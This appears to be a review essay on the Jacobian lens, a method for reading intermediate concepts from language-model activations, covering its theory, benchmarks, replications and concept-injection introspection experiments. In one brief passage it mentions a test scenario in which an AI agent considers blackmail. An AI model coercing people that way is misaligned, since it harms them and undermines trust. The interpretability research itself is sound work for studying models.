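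The average of several Jacobians may not resemble any of them. Suppose one prompt's Jacobian doubles the first coordinate of an activation and erases the second, while another prompt's does the reverse. Their average leaves both coordinates unchanged, though neither Jacobian does. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. In all four models, the average's pattern of strong and weak directions differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

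They then worked out which directions remain strong in the average. For an input direction v of length one, the size of the averaged response is

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a is the average size of the change in the final vector after a small push along v. It is large when the push grows from layer to layer or still has an effect many tokens later. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the push has the same effect at every later position, and it falls towards 0 as the effects at different positions cancel. The context coherence ρ_c measures the same agreement across texts. A direction with magnitude 3 whose effect reverses in half of all texts has a context coherence of 0 and disappears from the average, while a direction with magnitude 1 and the same effect everywhere keeps its full magnitude.

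The equation holds for any set of Jacobians because each coherence is a ratio defined to make the three factors multiply out, so it gives no reason to expect that a real language model has directions with high coherence. Ostrow and colleagues add a more specific model, in which each Jacobian is a sum of modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Shared modes use the same two directions in every text, while context-specific modes do not.

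The theory depends mainly on the assumptions that the context-specific part is no stronger than the shared part and that its effects overlap little between texts. If the overlap is η, averaging shrinks the context-specific part to at most √η times the strongest shared mode, so an overlap of 1% would leave it at most a tenth as strong as that mode. The theory also assumes that growth across layers and persistence across tokens are independent.

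If this is right, the J-lens should favour content that stays relevant for a while, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes with every word, such as parts of speech. The formula does not include how much the activations vary along a direction, so a direction can dominate the J-lens while accounting for almost none of the variance. This fits Anthropic's finding that J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance.

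To test the theory on a task where they could set each factor themselves, the researchers built a random process with three hidden states, each moving around a ring. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict tokens that only occasionally revealed the states. States that persisted longer had a higher magnitude, and states that moved faster had a lower lag coherence. For example, a state that jumps to the opposite side of the ring at every step pushes successive predictions in opposite directions. If half its effect carries over from one step to the next, its lag coherence is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or one third.

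The J-lens ranked the hidden states in the predicted order in every run when persistence varied, and in nearly every run when speed varied. In a third test, a key in the text sometimes reversed the meaning of the next token, which lowered context coherence. The ranking again matched the prediction, but the results were noisier, and the states differed less in coherence than the theory implied.

These transformers are tiny, so the experiments don't show how coherent concept directions are in a large model. The theory also averages only over later positions, whereas Anthropic's recipe includes the current one, where much of the energy lies. One proposal that worked in the toy task is to weight later positions by a wave instead of equally, which would bring out fast-changing content such as syntax.

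### Errors on a single prompt

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that the average has a precise meaning even when Jacobians vary greatly between texts. Of all small changes of a given size that could be added at every position of a layer, the change along a word's lens vector produces the largest average increase in that word's score before the final normalisation. On a particular prompt, the same change may have no effect or the opposite effect. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 1 in another, the average is +1, so the lens has the wrong sign for the second text, and a reader can't detect the error from the list of words.

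*JLD* (2026), a method for comparing images, stops opposite effects from cancelling by squaring each response before averaging. The squared average can identify directions that matter to the output, but it loses the sign of each effect, so it couldn't replace the J-lens for deciding which word a direction favours.

A further error comes from treating the remaining layers as linear. Derivatives are exact only for tiny changes, but the J-lens multiplies the whole activation by J. Steering experiments by Guo and colleagues give some idea of how large a change a derivative can handle. When they pushed along a feature's direction by about its largest natural strength, the derivative predicted the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, the effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases.

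The usual linear approximation around a typical activation h₀ also includes a constant:

f(h) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h − h₀)

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez and colleagues kept this constant in their maps for single relations, such as from musicians to instruments. According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), unless researchers scale up the rest of the map, the constant dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every musician. The J-lens avoids this problem by leaving the constant out, but as a result its scores don't approximate the model's final scores. Hernandez and colleagues also had to assume that the model was nearly linear within a relation and that deviations averaged out. Both assumptions are harder to justify across a thousand unrelated texts.

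### Why token directions might match concepts

A direction can survive averaging without corresponding to any word. Ostrow and colleagues show that each word's lens vector is a weighted mixture of the surviving directions. A direction gets more weight if it is strong in the average and if its effect on the final vector aligns with the word's row of the unembedding. A direction whose effect doesn't align well with any single word's row is therefore spread over many lens vectors.

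The invited reviewer expects many such mismatches. For example, many models split numbers into single digits, but a model that computes 22 as an intermediate result probably has a direction for 22 itself. A richer vocabulary can help. Qwen has single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and the reviewer's team found them in J-lens lists for ambiguous sentences.

The match is often good enough to be useful, and the review suggests this is because one common use of a concept is to say it. In the Michael Jordan example, the derivative of a later "basketball" score should therefore point partly along the direction in which the model stored the fact. If other computations use the same direction, the lens also finds what they use.

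The review's second suggestion, a best guess, is that training may draw a word's stored direction towards its output direction. Many parts of a model have to use the same direction for "basketball", but almost any direction would do. Each training example involves only some of these parts and may push the stored direction in a fairly arbitrary way. If the pushes tend even slightly towards the word's output direction, that tendency adds up over many examples while the rest cancels out.

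The residual stream is another reason, because derivatives carry the unembedding's directions back through it to earlier layers. Murphy and Brostow measured how similarly language models from five families arrange 1,456 words, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and matching ones score 1. J-lens vectors from late layers scored 0.78. When they reset the layers to random weights and kept only the trained unembedding, the score was still 0.57. A sensible arrangement of words is therefore weak evidence that a lens has found anything the layers learned.

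The trained layers also contribute to the arrangement of lens vectors. After the researchers removed the part that the unembedding could explain, the remaining similarity between models rose with depth from 0.40 to 0.54, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. But two models can arrange their lens vectors alike without using those directions for intermediate concepts, so testing whether a lens finds such concepts requires prompts where the right ones are known.

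## Tests with known intermediate concepts

A recovery test checks whether a lens shows the known hidden step in a prompt, such as the spider in the question about legs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens on six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each intermediate concept is a single-token word. Anthropic's researchers read the lens output at one chosen token position in each prompt, so showing the word at another position did not count.

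### Scoring a lens

A lens produces a list at every layer, and the right layer for a concept isn't known beforehand. The test therefore counts a concept as recovered if it is among the top k words at any layer. For a set of N concepts,

pass@k = (number of concepts whose best rank at any layer is k or better) / N

Any single k would be arbitrary, so the researchers plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve. They scaled the area so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If the largest k were 1,000, a concept with a best rank of 10 would score 2/3, and one with a best rank of 100 would score 1/3.

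Counting a hit at any layer gives a lens many chances to list the right word by luck, but such hits are still rare. Anthropic's results cover 25 evenly spaced layers, so the top-ten lists have 250 places in total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a lens that ranked tokens at random would list a given token at some layer about 0.5% of the time.

Related words are a bigger problem, because "webs" might put "spider" on the list even if the model never uses that concept to find the number of legs. The score also ignores wrong words, so a lens that rarely misses the concept can have a high pass@k even if most of the other words it lists are noise. Anthropic's researchers write that they could not make sense of the top words at some positions, and they have not measured how often this happens.

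### The J-lens came first on all six sets

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens had the highest score on every set, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. The J-lens beat the logit lens by a small margin on factual questions and associations, but by a large margin on the other four sets.

One factual question had "Mars" as its hidden step and "red" as its answer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth its top words were fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of depth onward, and "Mars" appeared only further down its list at some layers.

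The logit lens did worst on unusual inputs, such as the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein or a face drawn in text characters. On these it produced mostly noise, while the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts. Anthropic's researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the lenses' weaknesses, so the results don't show how common such failures are. The researchers still consider the logit lens very useful in practice because it finds much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers.

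*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model that had to think of a sport without naming it. At one middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation.

### Why next-token prediction reverses the order

Anthropic's researchers also scored the lenses on how well they predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens now scored highest at every depth, and the J-lens scored lowest through most of the network.

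The two tests give high scores to different answers. On the spider prompt, a method scores well on the recovery test if it shows "spider" and on the prediction test if it shows "8", which is also what the tuned lens is fitted to show.

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens uses the early layers to predict what kind of token is coming, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every later layer. The researchers call this "skipping ahead". On the fluorescent protein sequence, for example, it gave the next letter.

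Skipping ahead would also explain why the tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the poetry and association sets. At the positions the researchers read in those prompts, the next token is a line break or a period. A lens can predict that token without showing the planned rhyme or the associated word.

The recovery test distinguishes the J-lens from a bad lens. A low prediction score is not evidence for the J-lens, because a lens that listed random words would also get one.

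### What the lists contain at each depth

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier readable layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next token of the sentence.

Anthropic's researchers found the same broad pattern across many texts:

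| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Noise | Mostly the same guess for every input |
| 38–58% | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | Mostly noise | The eventual output |
| 62–92% | Intermediate concepts | Many of the same concepts | The eventual output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

They placed the boundaries at about 38% and 92% using several statistics. One was how often the J-lens's top word stays the same from one token position to the next. This was near chance in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end, which suggests that the middle layers hold topics that last for several words. Another was how often the list contained the model's next token, which rose steeply only in the last few layers.

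Arithmetic is a stricter test because both the values and the order of the hidden steps are known. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model that works step by step computes 21, then 42, then 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, all three numbers rose together in the J-lens's ranking through the early workspace layers. 21 reached first place at about 71% of depth, 42 reached it about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Association could explain why all three numbers rose, but it wouldn't explain why they reached first place in the order of the calculation.

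### Whether the early noise comes from the model or the lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or contain it in a form the J-lens can't read.

There are good reasons to suspect the lens in the early layers. The J-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary lie in a small part of the available space there, so the lens has trouble telling words apart whatever the activation contains. The averaged Jacobian is also less accurate in these layers, as measurements on Qwen3-8B and GPT-2-medium showed.

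Other evidence, from a measurement that doesn't use a lens, suggests that the model itself changes at about 38% of depth. Anthropic's researchers replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' input vectors. They gradually shifted the blend from one country to the other and measured which country's unblended activation the result was closer to.

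In the early layers, the activation followed the blend smoothly, so a 60:40 mixture stayed roughly 60:40. From about 38% of depth, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The boundary is therefore probably not just a product of the J-lens. But the experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers lack content the model could express. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens well before that depth.

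### Concepts longer than one token

All six prompt sets use single-token concepts, the only ones the J-lens can show in full. In a test scenario where an AI agent considers blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext". It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, as two separate words. A reader has to combine the pieces and may miss a concept whose pieces are common words.

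Computing a J-lens vector for "blackmail" directly is difficult because the model has to produce the first part of the word before it can give a probability for the second. Anthropic's template lens avoids this by using examples of text that leads up to the word:

1. Start with a list of about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word w, have Claude write short passages on varied topics that lead up to w but stop just before it. The passages must not contain w.
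3. Run the model on the passages and average the activations at the last position. This gives μ_w, the typical activation when the model is about to say w.
4. Subtract μ, the average over all words, and correct for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

The formula for the resulting vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The inner product of an activation with t_w gives the word's score.

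Stein's lemma links this vector to the J-lens. For a Gaussian activation x and a smooth function g,

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

If g(x) is the probability that the model outputs w next, the left side is an average derivative, close to what the J-lens computes for a single token. On the right side, weighting each activation by this probability gives P(w)(μ_w − μ), where P(w) is the overall probability of w. Apart from P(w) and λ, the right side is the template vector.

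The argument has the same weaknesses as the one that treats the J-lens as a forecast. The template lens is a kind of regression, so it is more similar to the tuned lens than the J-lens is.

Anthropic's researchers tested both lenses on 126 multi-step questions whose hidden concepts were one to four tokens long, counting how often each lens placed the concept in its top ten. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success rate fell sharply as concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over a concept's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. On single tokens, it was slightly worse than the J-lens in this set and slightly better in an earlier set of 50 questions.

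Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers. A few words appear near the top of its lists for many unrelated texts, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. Even at the final layer, the word the model was about to output was in the top ten only 67% of the time. The method also needs a few hundred model runs per word, or a few million for the whole vocabulary.

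The template lens can also reveal only phrases from a vocabulary chosen in advance. A longer vocabulary wouldn't show how the concepts are related. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify whether the spider has eight legs or there are eight spiders. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, includes a template lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

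### Replications on Qwen models

The invited reviewer and two collaborators replicated the J-lens findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and left out the first four positions, where activations are unusually large.

They also looked more closely at the whole-phrase Chinese tokens in the lists for ambiguous sentences, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). These phrases appeared in the J-lens after the English line "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break. The line looks like ordinary prose until the break suggests a song or a poem. "Song" or "poem" appeared in the lens shortly after the Chinese phrases.

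The researchers called these phrases "interpretative meta-tokens" because they seem to describe what the model is doing with the text. The phrases also appeared in crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the phrases became less common and the genre appeared earlier.

This finding was exploratory, with no correct answer fixed in advance. The phrases might appear as the model works out the genre, or they might only reflect that a sentence is confusing. English-language models may have similar concepts that the J-lens can't show because no single English token expresses them.

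A much smaller Qwen model provides a closer repeat of Anthropic's benchmark. *The Jacobian lens*, a page in an online guide to how language models work, fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 Wikipedia texts and used Anthropic's own six prompt sets. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all of them:

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
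| Multi-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The scores for association and poetry are so low that the J-lens's lead there means little. The low scores don't necessarily show that the lens failed, because a model this small may not plan its rhymes at all. The invited reviewer recommends choosing questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, because a lens can't detect a hidden step that the model never takes.

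A lens can show relevant concepts even when the model gets the answer wrong. When the small Qwen model was given "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"), "season" and "summer" were near the top of its J-lens lists at layers 16 and 17 of 24. But the model gave "année" ("year") a probability of 67% and the correct answer, "automne" ("autumn"), only 2%.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

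The failed replication on GPT-2 did not use prompts with hidden steps. Its main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Since the J-lens also does worse on this test in Sonnet 4.5, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

The replication's second test is harder to dismiss. It measured the probability that each lens gave to tokens one to five places ahead. The J-lens should do better on this test because it averages effects on later tokens. In GPT-2 small, however, it gave the correct token a probability thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller but grew for tokens further ahead.

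A coding error is unlikely, because the lens's derivatives matched direct measurements on the model to within one part in a million. A lack of data is also unlikely to be the cause, since using 150 texts instead of 30 barely changed the results.

Model size might contribute, but the different scoring and the peculiarities of GPT-2 seem more likely causes than size alone. Qwen3.5-0.8B is only about twice as large as GPT-2-medium, and the J-lens worked on it. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. GPT-2's outlier coordinates also distort the averaged Jacobian. Recovery tests on GPT-2, with questions simple enough for it to answer, would help separate the possible causes.

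The replication also shows that a ranking score can be misleading. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top words were just nine different filler words, which are often right in any text.

### Correct answers that a model does not give

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the J-lens to look for correct answers behind a model's mistakes. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, which was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Italian and English text. For each of 25 facts, they put the same falsehood into a prompt in five different ways. For example, a prompt might ask how many people live in Milan, the capital of Italy.

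The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt merely presupposed it and asked about something else. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for only one to four facts. The model could therefore often give the correct answer when asked for it.

Davide and Collovà classed a case as "suppressed" if the model went along with a falsehood while the correct word still ranked near the top of the J-lens in the middle layers. They found 25 such cases. However, a high rank can have other causes. "Rome" might rank highly in a prompt about the capital of Italy only because "Rome" and "Italy" often occur together. Comparing its rank with those of other Italian cities, such as Florence, would help show whether the high rank reflects the correct answer or only the topic.

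### How the fitting texts affect the words

The same activation can produce different words depending on the texts used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one J-lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations in Qwen3.5-9B. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" (London).

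This is expected, because each lens averages derivatives over its own texts and so reflects the effect typical of them. In English text, strengthening the concept of London makes the model more likely to write "London" later, while in Chinese text it makes "伦敦" more likely.

Across 80 prompts and four layers, the two lenses disagreed on the top word in 51% to 80% of cases, depending on the layer. In Mistral's open model Ministral-3-8B, they disagreed in 64% to 100% of cases. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed in only 1% to 10%, so the choice of language matters far more than the choice of texts. English and German lenses also disagreed often, even though the two languages share an alphabet and the researchers had excluded words that look alike in both.

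To find out whether different words reflected the same content, the researchers split each word's row in the unembedding into features shared across the vocabulary:

w_v = μ + z_{v,1}d₁ + z_{v,2}d₂ + … + r_v

Here w_v is the row for word v, μ is the average row, d_i is the direction of feature i, z_{v,i} is that feature's weight in word v, and r_v is the remainder that the features don't capture. If a lens passes the vector h to the unembedding, feature i contributes z_{v,i}(h · d_i) to the word's score. The same feature made the largest contribution for both "London" and "伦敦".

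When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words, the same feature dominated both scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. Some disagreements are therefore close to translations of one word, but in others the lenses also emphasise different content.

These results weaken one of Anthropic's interpretations. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, which Anthropic's researchers took as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English". He et al. object that the language of the words a lens shows doesn't establish the language of the model's computation. The invited reviewer raised a related concern that English words might rank higher simply because their unembedding rows have larger norms.

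The language of the fitting texts can also distort a recovery test. If the expected answer is "London", a lens that shows "伦敦" counts as a failure even though that is Chinese for "London". A fair comparison between lenses fitted on different languages would have to count translations as correct.

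## Tests of whether the model can report what the readout names

In a report test, the model is asked what it has in mind, and its answer is compared with the lens's words. This replaces comparing those words with a hidden step known in advance. If the two agree, and changing the content the lens reads also changes the answer, the readout has found something the model can put into words.

### Naming a silently chosen item

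In the simplest report test, Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends this test to fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals. For each category, Anthropic's researchers compared the ranking of ten candidate answers in the J-lens with their ranking in the model's next-token scores. The two rankings usually matched well, and the match improved towards the end of the workspace layers.

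They then swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the activations at every token position, and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger version, they picked the new item at random from the same category, excluding any already among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap put the new item in the top five in 88% of trials.

Without the swap, the match between lens and answer is weak evidence, because the researchers read the lens at the position that produces the answer, where any lens that tracks the next token would show some agreement. In a small test, they read the lens earlier, using seven prompts that told the model to think of an item but not to reveal it yet. The item the model later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens somewhere in the instruction. This was typically not so in the base model, which has not been trained as an assistant.

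### Injecting a thought into the question

The second experiment concerns content that the model could report but is not about to mention. Anthropic's researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what, if anything, it detected. They wrote the start of its response, which claimed to have detected a thought, and let the model name the thought. With nothing injected, the model's most likely word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the question, which suggested that the answer drew on whatever the lens showed there.

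To check this, they added a single lens vector at every position of the user's turn, without directly editing the activations of the response. The model named the injected concept in most trials. With the "lightning" vector, it wrote the same words as it had without the vector until it had to name the thought, and then wrote "lightning". The vector therefore affected the output only where the concept was needed, after attention had carried the content over from the question, instead of constantly pushing the model towards a word.

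Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, this experiment tests whether the model can name an injected concept, not whether it would have noticed the injection unprompted.

### How often models notice an injection

The protocol comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by taking the activation just before a model's response to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. A trial succeeded only if the model responded coherently, reported detecting an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

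The required order excludes cases where a model detects the concept only from its own output. For instance, after one injection of "amphitheaters", the model denied any injected thought, mentioned amphitheaters in the middle of the denial, and then changed its answer.

An injection could also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used questions closer to the original one and found that injection could produce false yes answers. At one of the best settings for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, injection made the model claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate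 of reported injections at that setting, so some real detection remained. But at many other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that models often detect an injection without being able to name the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever the injected concept. Correct naming fell sharply when the injection ended with the prompt instead of continuing through the answer. Much of the correct naming in the usual protocol may therefore come from the injection steering the answer as the model writes it. The J-lens experiment avoids this problem because its injection ended with the user's turn.

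*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected direction and names it in largely different layers. The paper treats naming as less interesting, because adding a "bread" direction in a late layer would naturally make the model write "bread". Detection depended on training. The base model reported an injection in about 42% of trials without one, at least as often as in trials with one. In the finished model, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection about sixfold but also caused a few false positives. A model's failure to report something may therefore reflect a learned tendency not to claim internal states.

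The wording of the prompt matters too. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into the stored activations of earlier text and then asked the model about them. The injection had a negligible effect on the answer by default, but when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access those earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false positives.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested whether models that process images can tell an injected concept from something visible in the picture. Gemma 3 27B often could, while Qwen3-VL-8B detected most injections but could almost never name the concept.

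| Source | Model | Detected | Detected and named | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
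| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma 3 27B | – | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | 0 |

The rates are only roughly comparable. The studies used different prompts, layers and strengths, and Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent responses.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that if every trial is either normal or injected, a model can succeed by detecting that its state is unusual, without representing that anyone changed it. They added trials in which the prompt steered the model towards a concept and nobody edited the activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report the injection's position as well, and argues that the reports draw on a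 representation of the internal state. However, a signal that something is unusual at one position could also produce a correct answer.

According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers who use random vectors as controls usually give them the same length as the concept vector, which makes the two disturbances equal in size but does not ensure that they damage the model's processing equally.

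Much of this dispute doesn't matter for judging a readout, because a model may be able to report content without representing itself as having it. But a probe can also detect content that influences a model's behaviour and that the model doesn't report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and remained decodable at the point where the model formed its answer. The researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports than the controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

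### The circularity objection

Adding the "Rugby" lens vector makes the model more likely to answer "Rugby". This is expected, because Anthropic computed the lens vectors from their average effect on output words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that this method guarantees some link between the lens and what the model reports.

This objection applies more to the naming experiment than to the injected-thought experiment, where the concept changed one word well after the injection without changing the words before it. The J-lens averages over later tokens, but most of the strong effects that *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measured in Qwen3-8B were on the next few tokens. The method does not guarantee that a vector built largely from such effects will affect the output only once the relevant question is asked.

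Anthropic's researchers gave a more general reply, based on vectors made without the lens. They used Lindsey's "Tell me about" method to get a vector for each concept, then used gradient pursuit to split it into a J-space part, made of up to 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. If the link to report were spread evenly over the concept's representation, the remainder should account for most of that link.

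They repeated the naming experiment with each part, after scaling all the changes to the same size:

| Direction of the swap | New item in the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Similarly, in the injected-thought experiment, the J-space part produced reports nearly as often as the lens vectors did, while the remainder produced few even at several times the strength.

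The remainder's small effect might still have come through the J-space, because later layers could have recomputed the concept from the remainder and written the result along the lens vectors. The researchers therefore repeated the test while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. The remainder's effect then fell to zero for swaps and almost to zero for injections.

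Scaling the parts to equal size favours the J-space part, because the remainder is nearly four times as long in the original vector. Variance is proportional to squared length, so the J-space part, with 6.5% of the variance, has about a quarter (√0.065) of the full vector's length, and the remainder has about 97%. The higher injection strengths make up for the scaling, but the 59% and 5% for swaps compare the parts at relative lengths they don't have in the model's own representation.

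A larger problem is that the split depends on the lens. Gradient pursuit leaves a remainder that is roughly perpendicular to the lens vectors it has picked, so the remainder adds almost nothing to the lens scores of the corresponding words. If the concept's name is one of those words, the experiment compares a part with a large average effect on that name to a part with almost none, and the 5% is close to what the definition predicts.

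However, the definition did not guarantee the whole result. An average over a thousand unrelated texts could have failed on these prompts. The remainder held 93% of the variance and could have led later layers to the concept by some nonlinear route, but it rarely did.

The test with fixed coordinates is harder to interpret because the researchers fixed them at every layer, including the last few, where a word's lens vector is nearly the same as its row in the unembedding. Fixing the coordinate there largely fixes the word's final score, which would block a report however the model arrived at it. This is less of a problem for questions whose answer is a different word from the concept, like the one about the spider's legs.

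The low variance doesn't show that the J-space is special either, because the averaging that Ostrow and colleagues analyse favours directions regardless of how much variance they account for.

Davide and Collovà independently tested whether word directions matter more than other readable directions. Removing the lens direction of the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of their 25 "suppressed" cases, in which Minerva-7B had gone along with a falsehood. They restored none by removing a random direction, the lens direction of an unrelated word, or the direction of a linear probe that told true from false statements with 77% accuracy.

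Removing the false word's direction should lower that word's score by construction, but this doesn't explain why the correct answer so often took its place. The comparison with the probe is harder to interpret, because the probe came from layer 10 and the word directions from layers 19 to 29. Directions taken straight from the unembedding also worked, so the result doesn't favour the J-lens over the logit lens.

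### Holding a concept in mind while copying

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Sonnet 4.5 can keep a thought in mind while doing something else, as people can. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence about the crooked painting. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens word at several layers, with "lemon" sometimes close behind. Other layers showed "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the act of concentrating rather than its content. The silent calculation of 3² − 2 used the same set-up. In a third task, the model had to count the characters in each line of a text. For a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" along with near misses such as 39 and 41.

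Over many trials, the researchers compared instructions to focus on a concept, instructions to ignore it, and prompts that didn't name it. For the first two tasks, a trial counted if the concept ranked first at any layer and position. The concept almost never ranked first without an instruction. When the model was told to focus on the concept, it ranked first in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore it, the rate was much lower but still above zero.

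These comparisons leave out the effect of the word itself, because a prompt that says "concentrate on citrus fruits" also mentions citrus fruits. An appendix adds prompts that only mention the target:

| Prompt | Target in the J-lens |
|---|---|
| Does not name the target | Almost never |
| Calls the target irrelevant | Well below the rate for a mention |
| Forbids thinking about it | About the same as for a mention |
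| Only mentions it | Most trials |
| Says to focus on it | Slightly more than for a mention |

For fruits and arithmetic, most of the apparent effect of the instruction to focus comes from naming the target. The low rate when the prompt calls the target irrelevant is better evidence that the model can control this content, because that prompt also names the target. The counting task gave different results, which also depended heavily on the wording. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct numbers among the top readouts ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings of the same instruction.

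Anthropic's researchers compare a model's failure to suppress a thought with the "white bear" effect in psychology, in which people told not to think of something think of it more than people given no instruction. The analogy holds only when the instruction to suppress a concept is compared with a prompt that doesn't mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how well a concept could be recovered from a model's activations. Recovery was best after a plain mention, weaker after an instruction to suppress the concept, and far weaker when the prompt didn't mention it. The instruction may raise the concept mainly because it contains the word.

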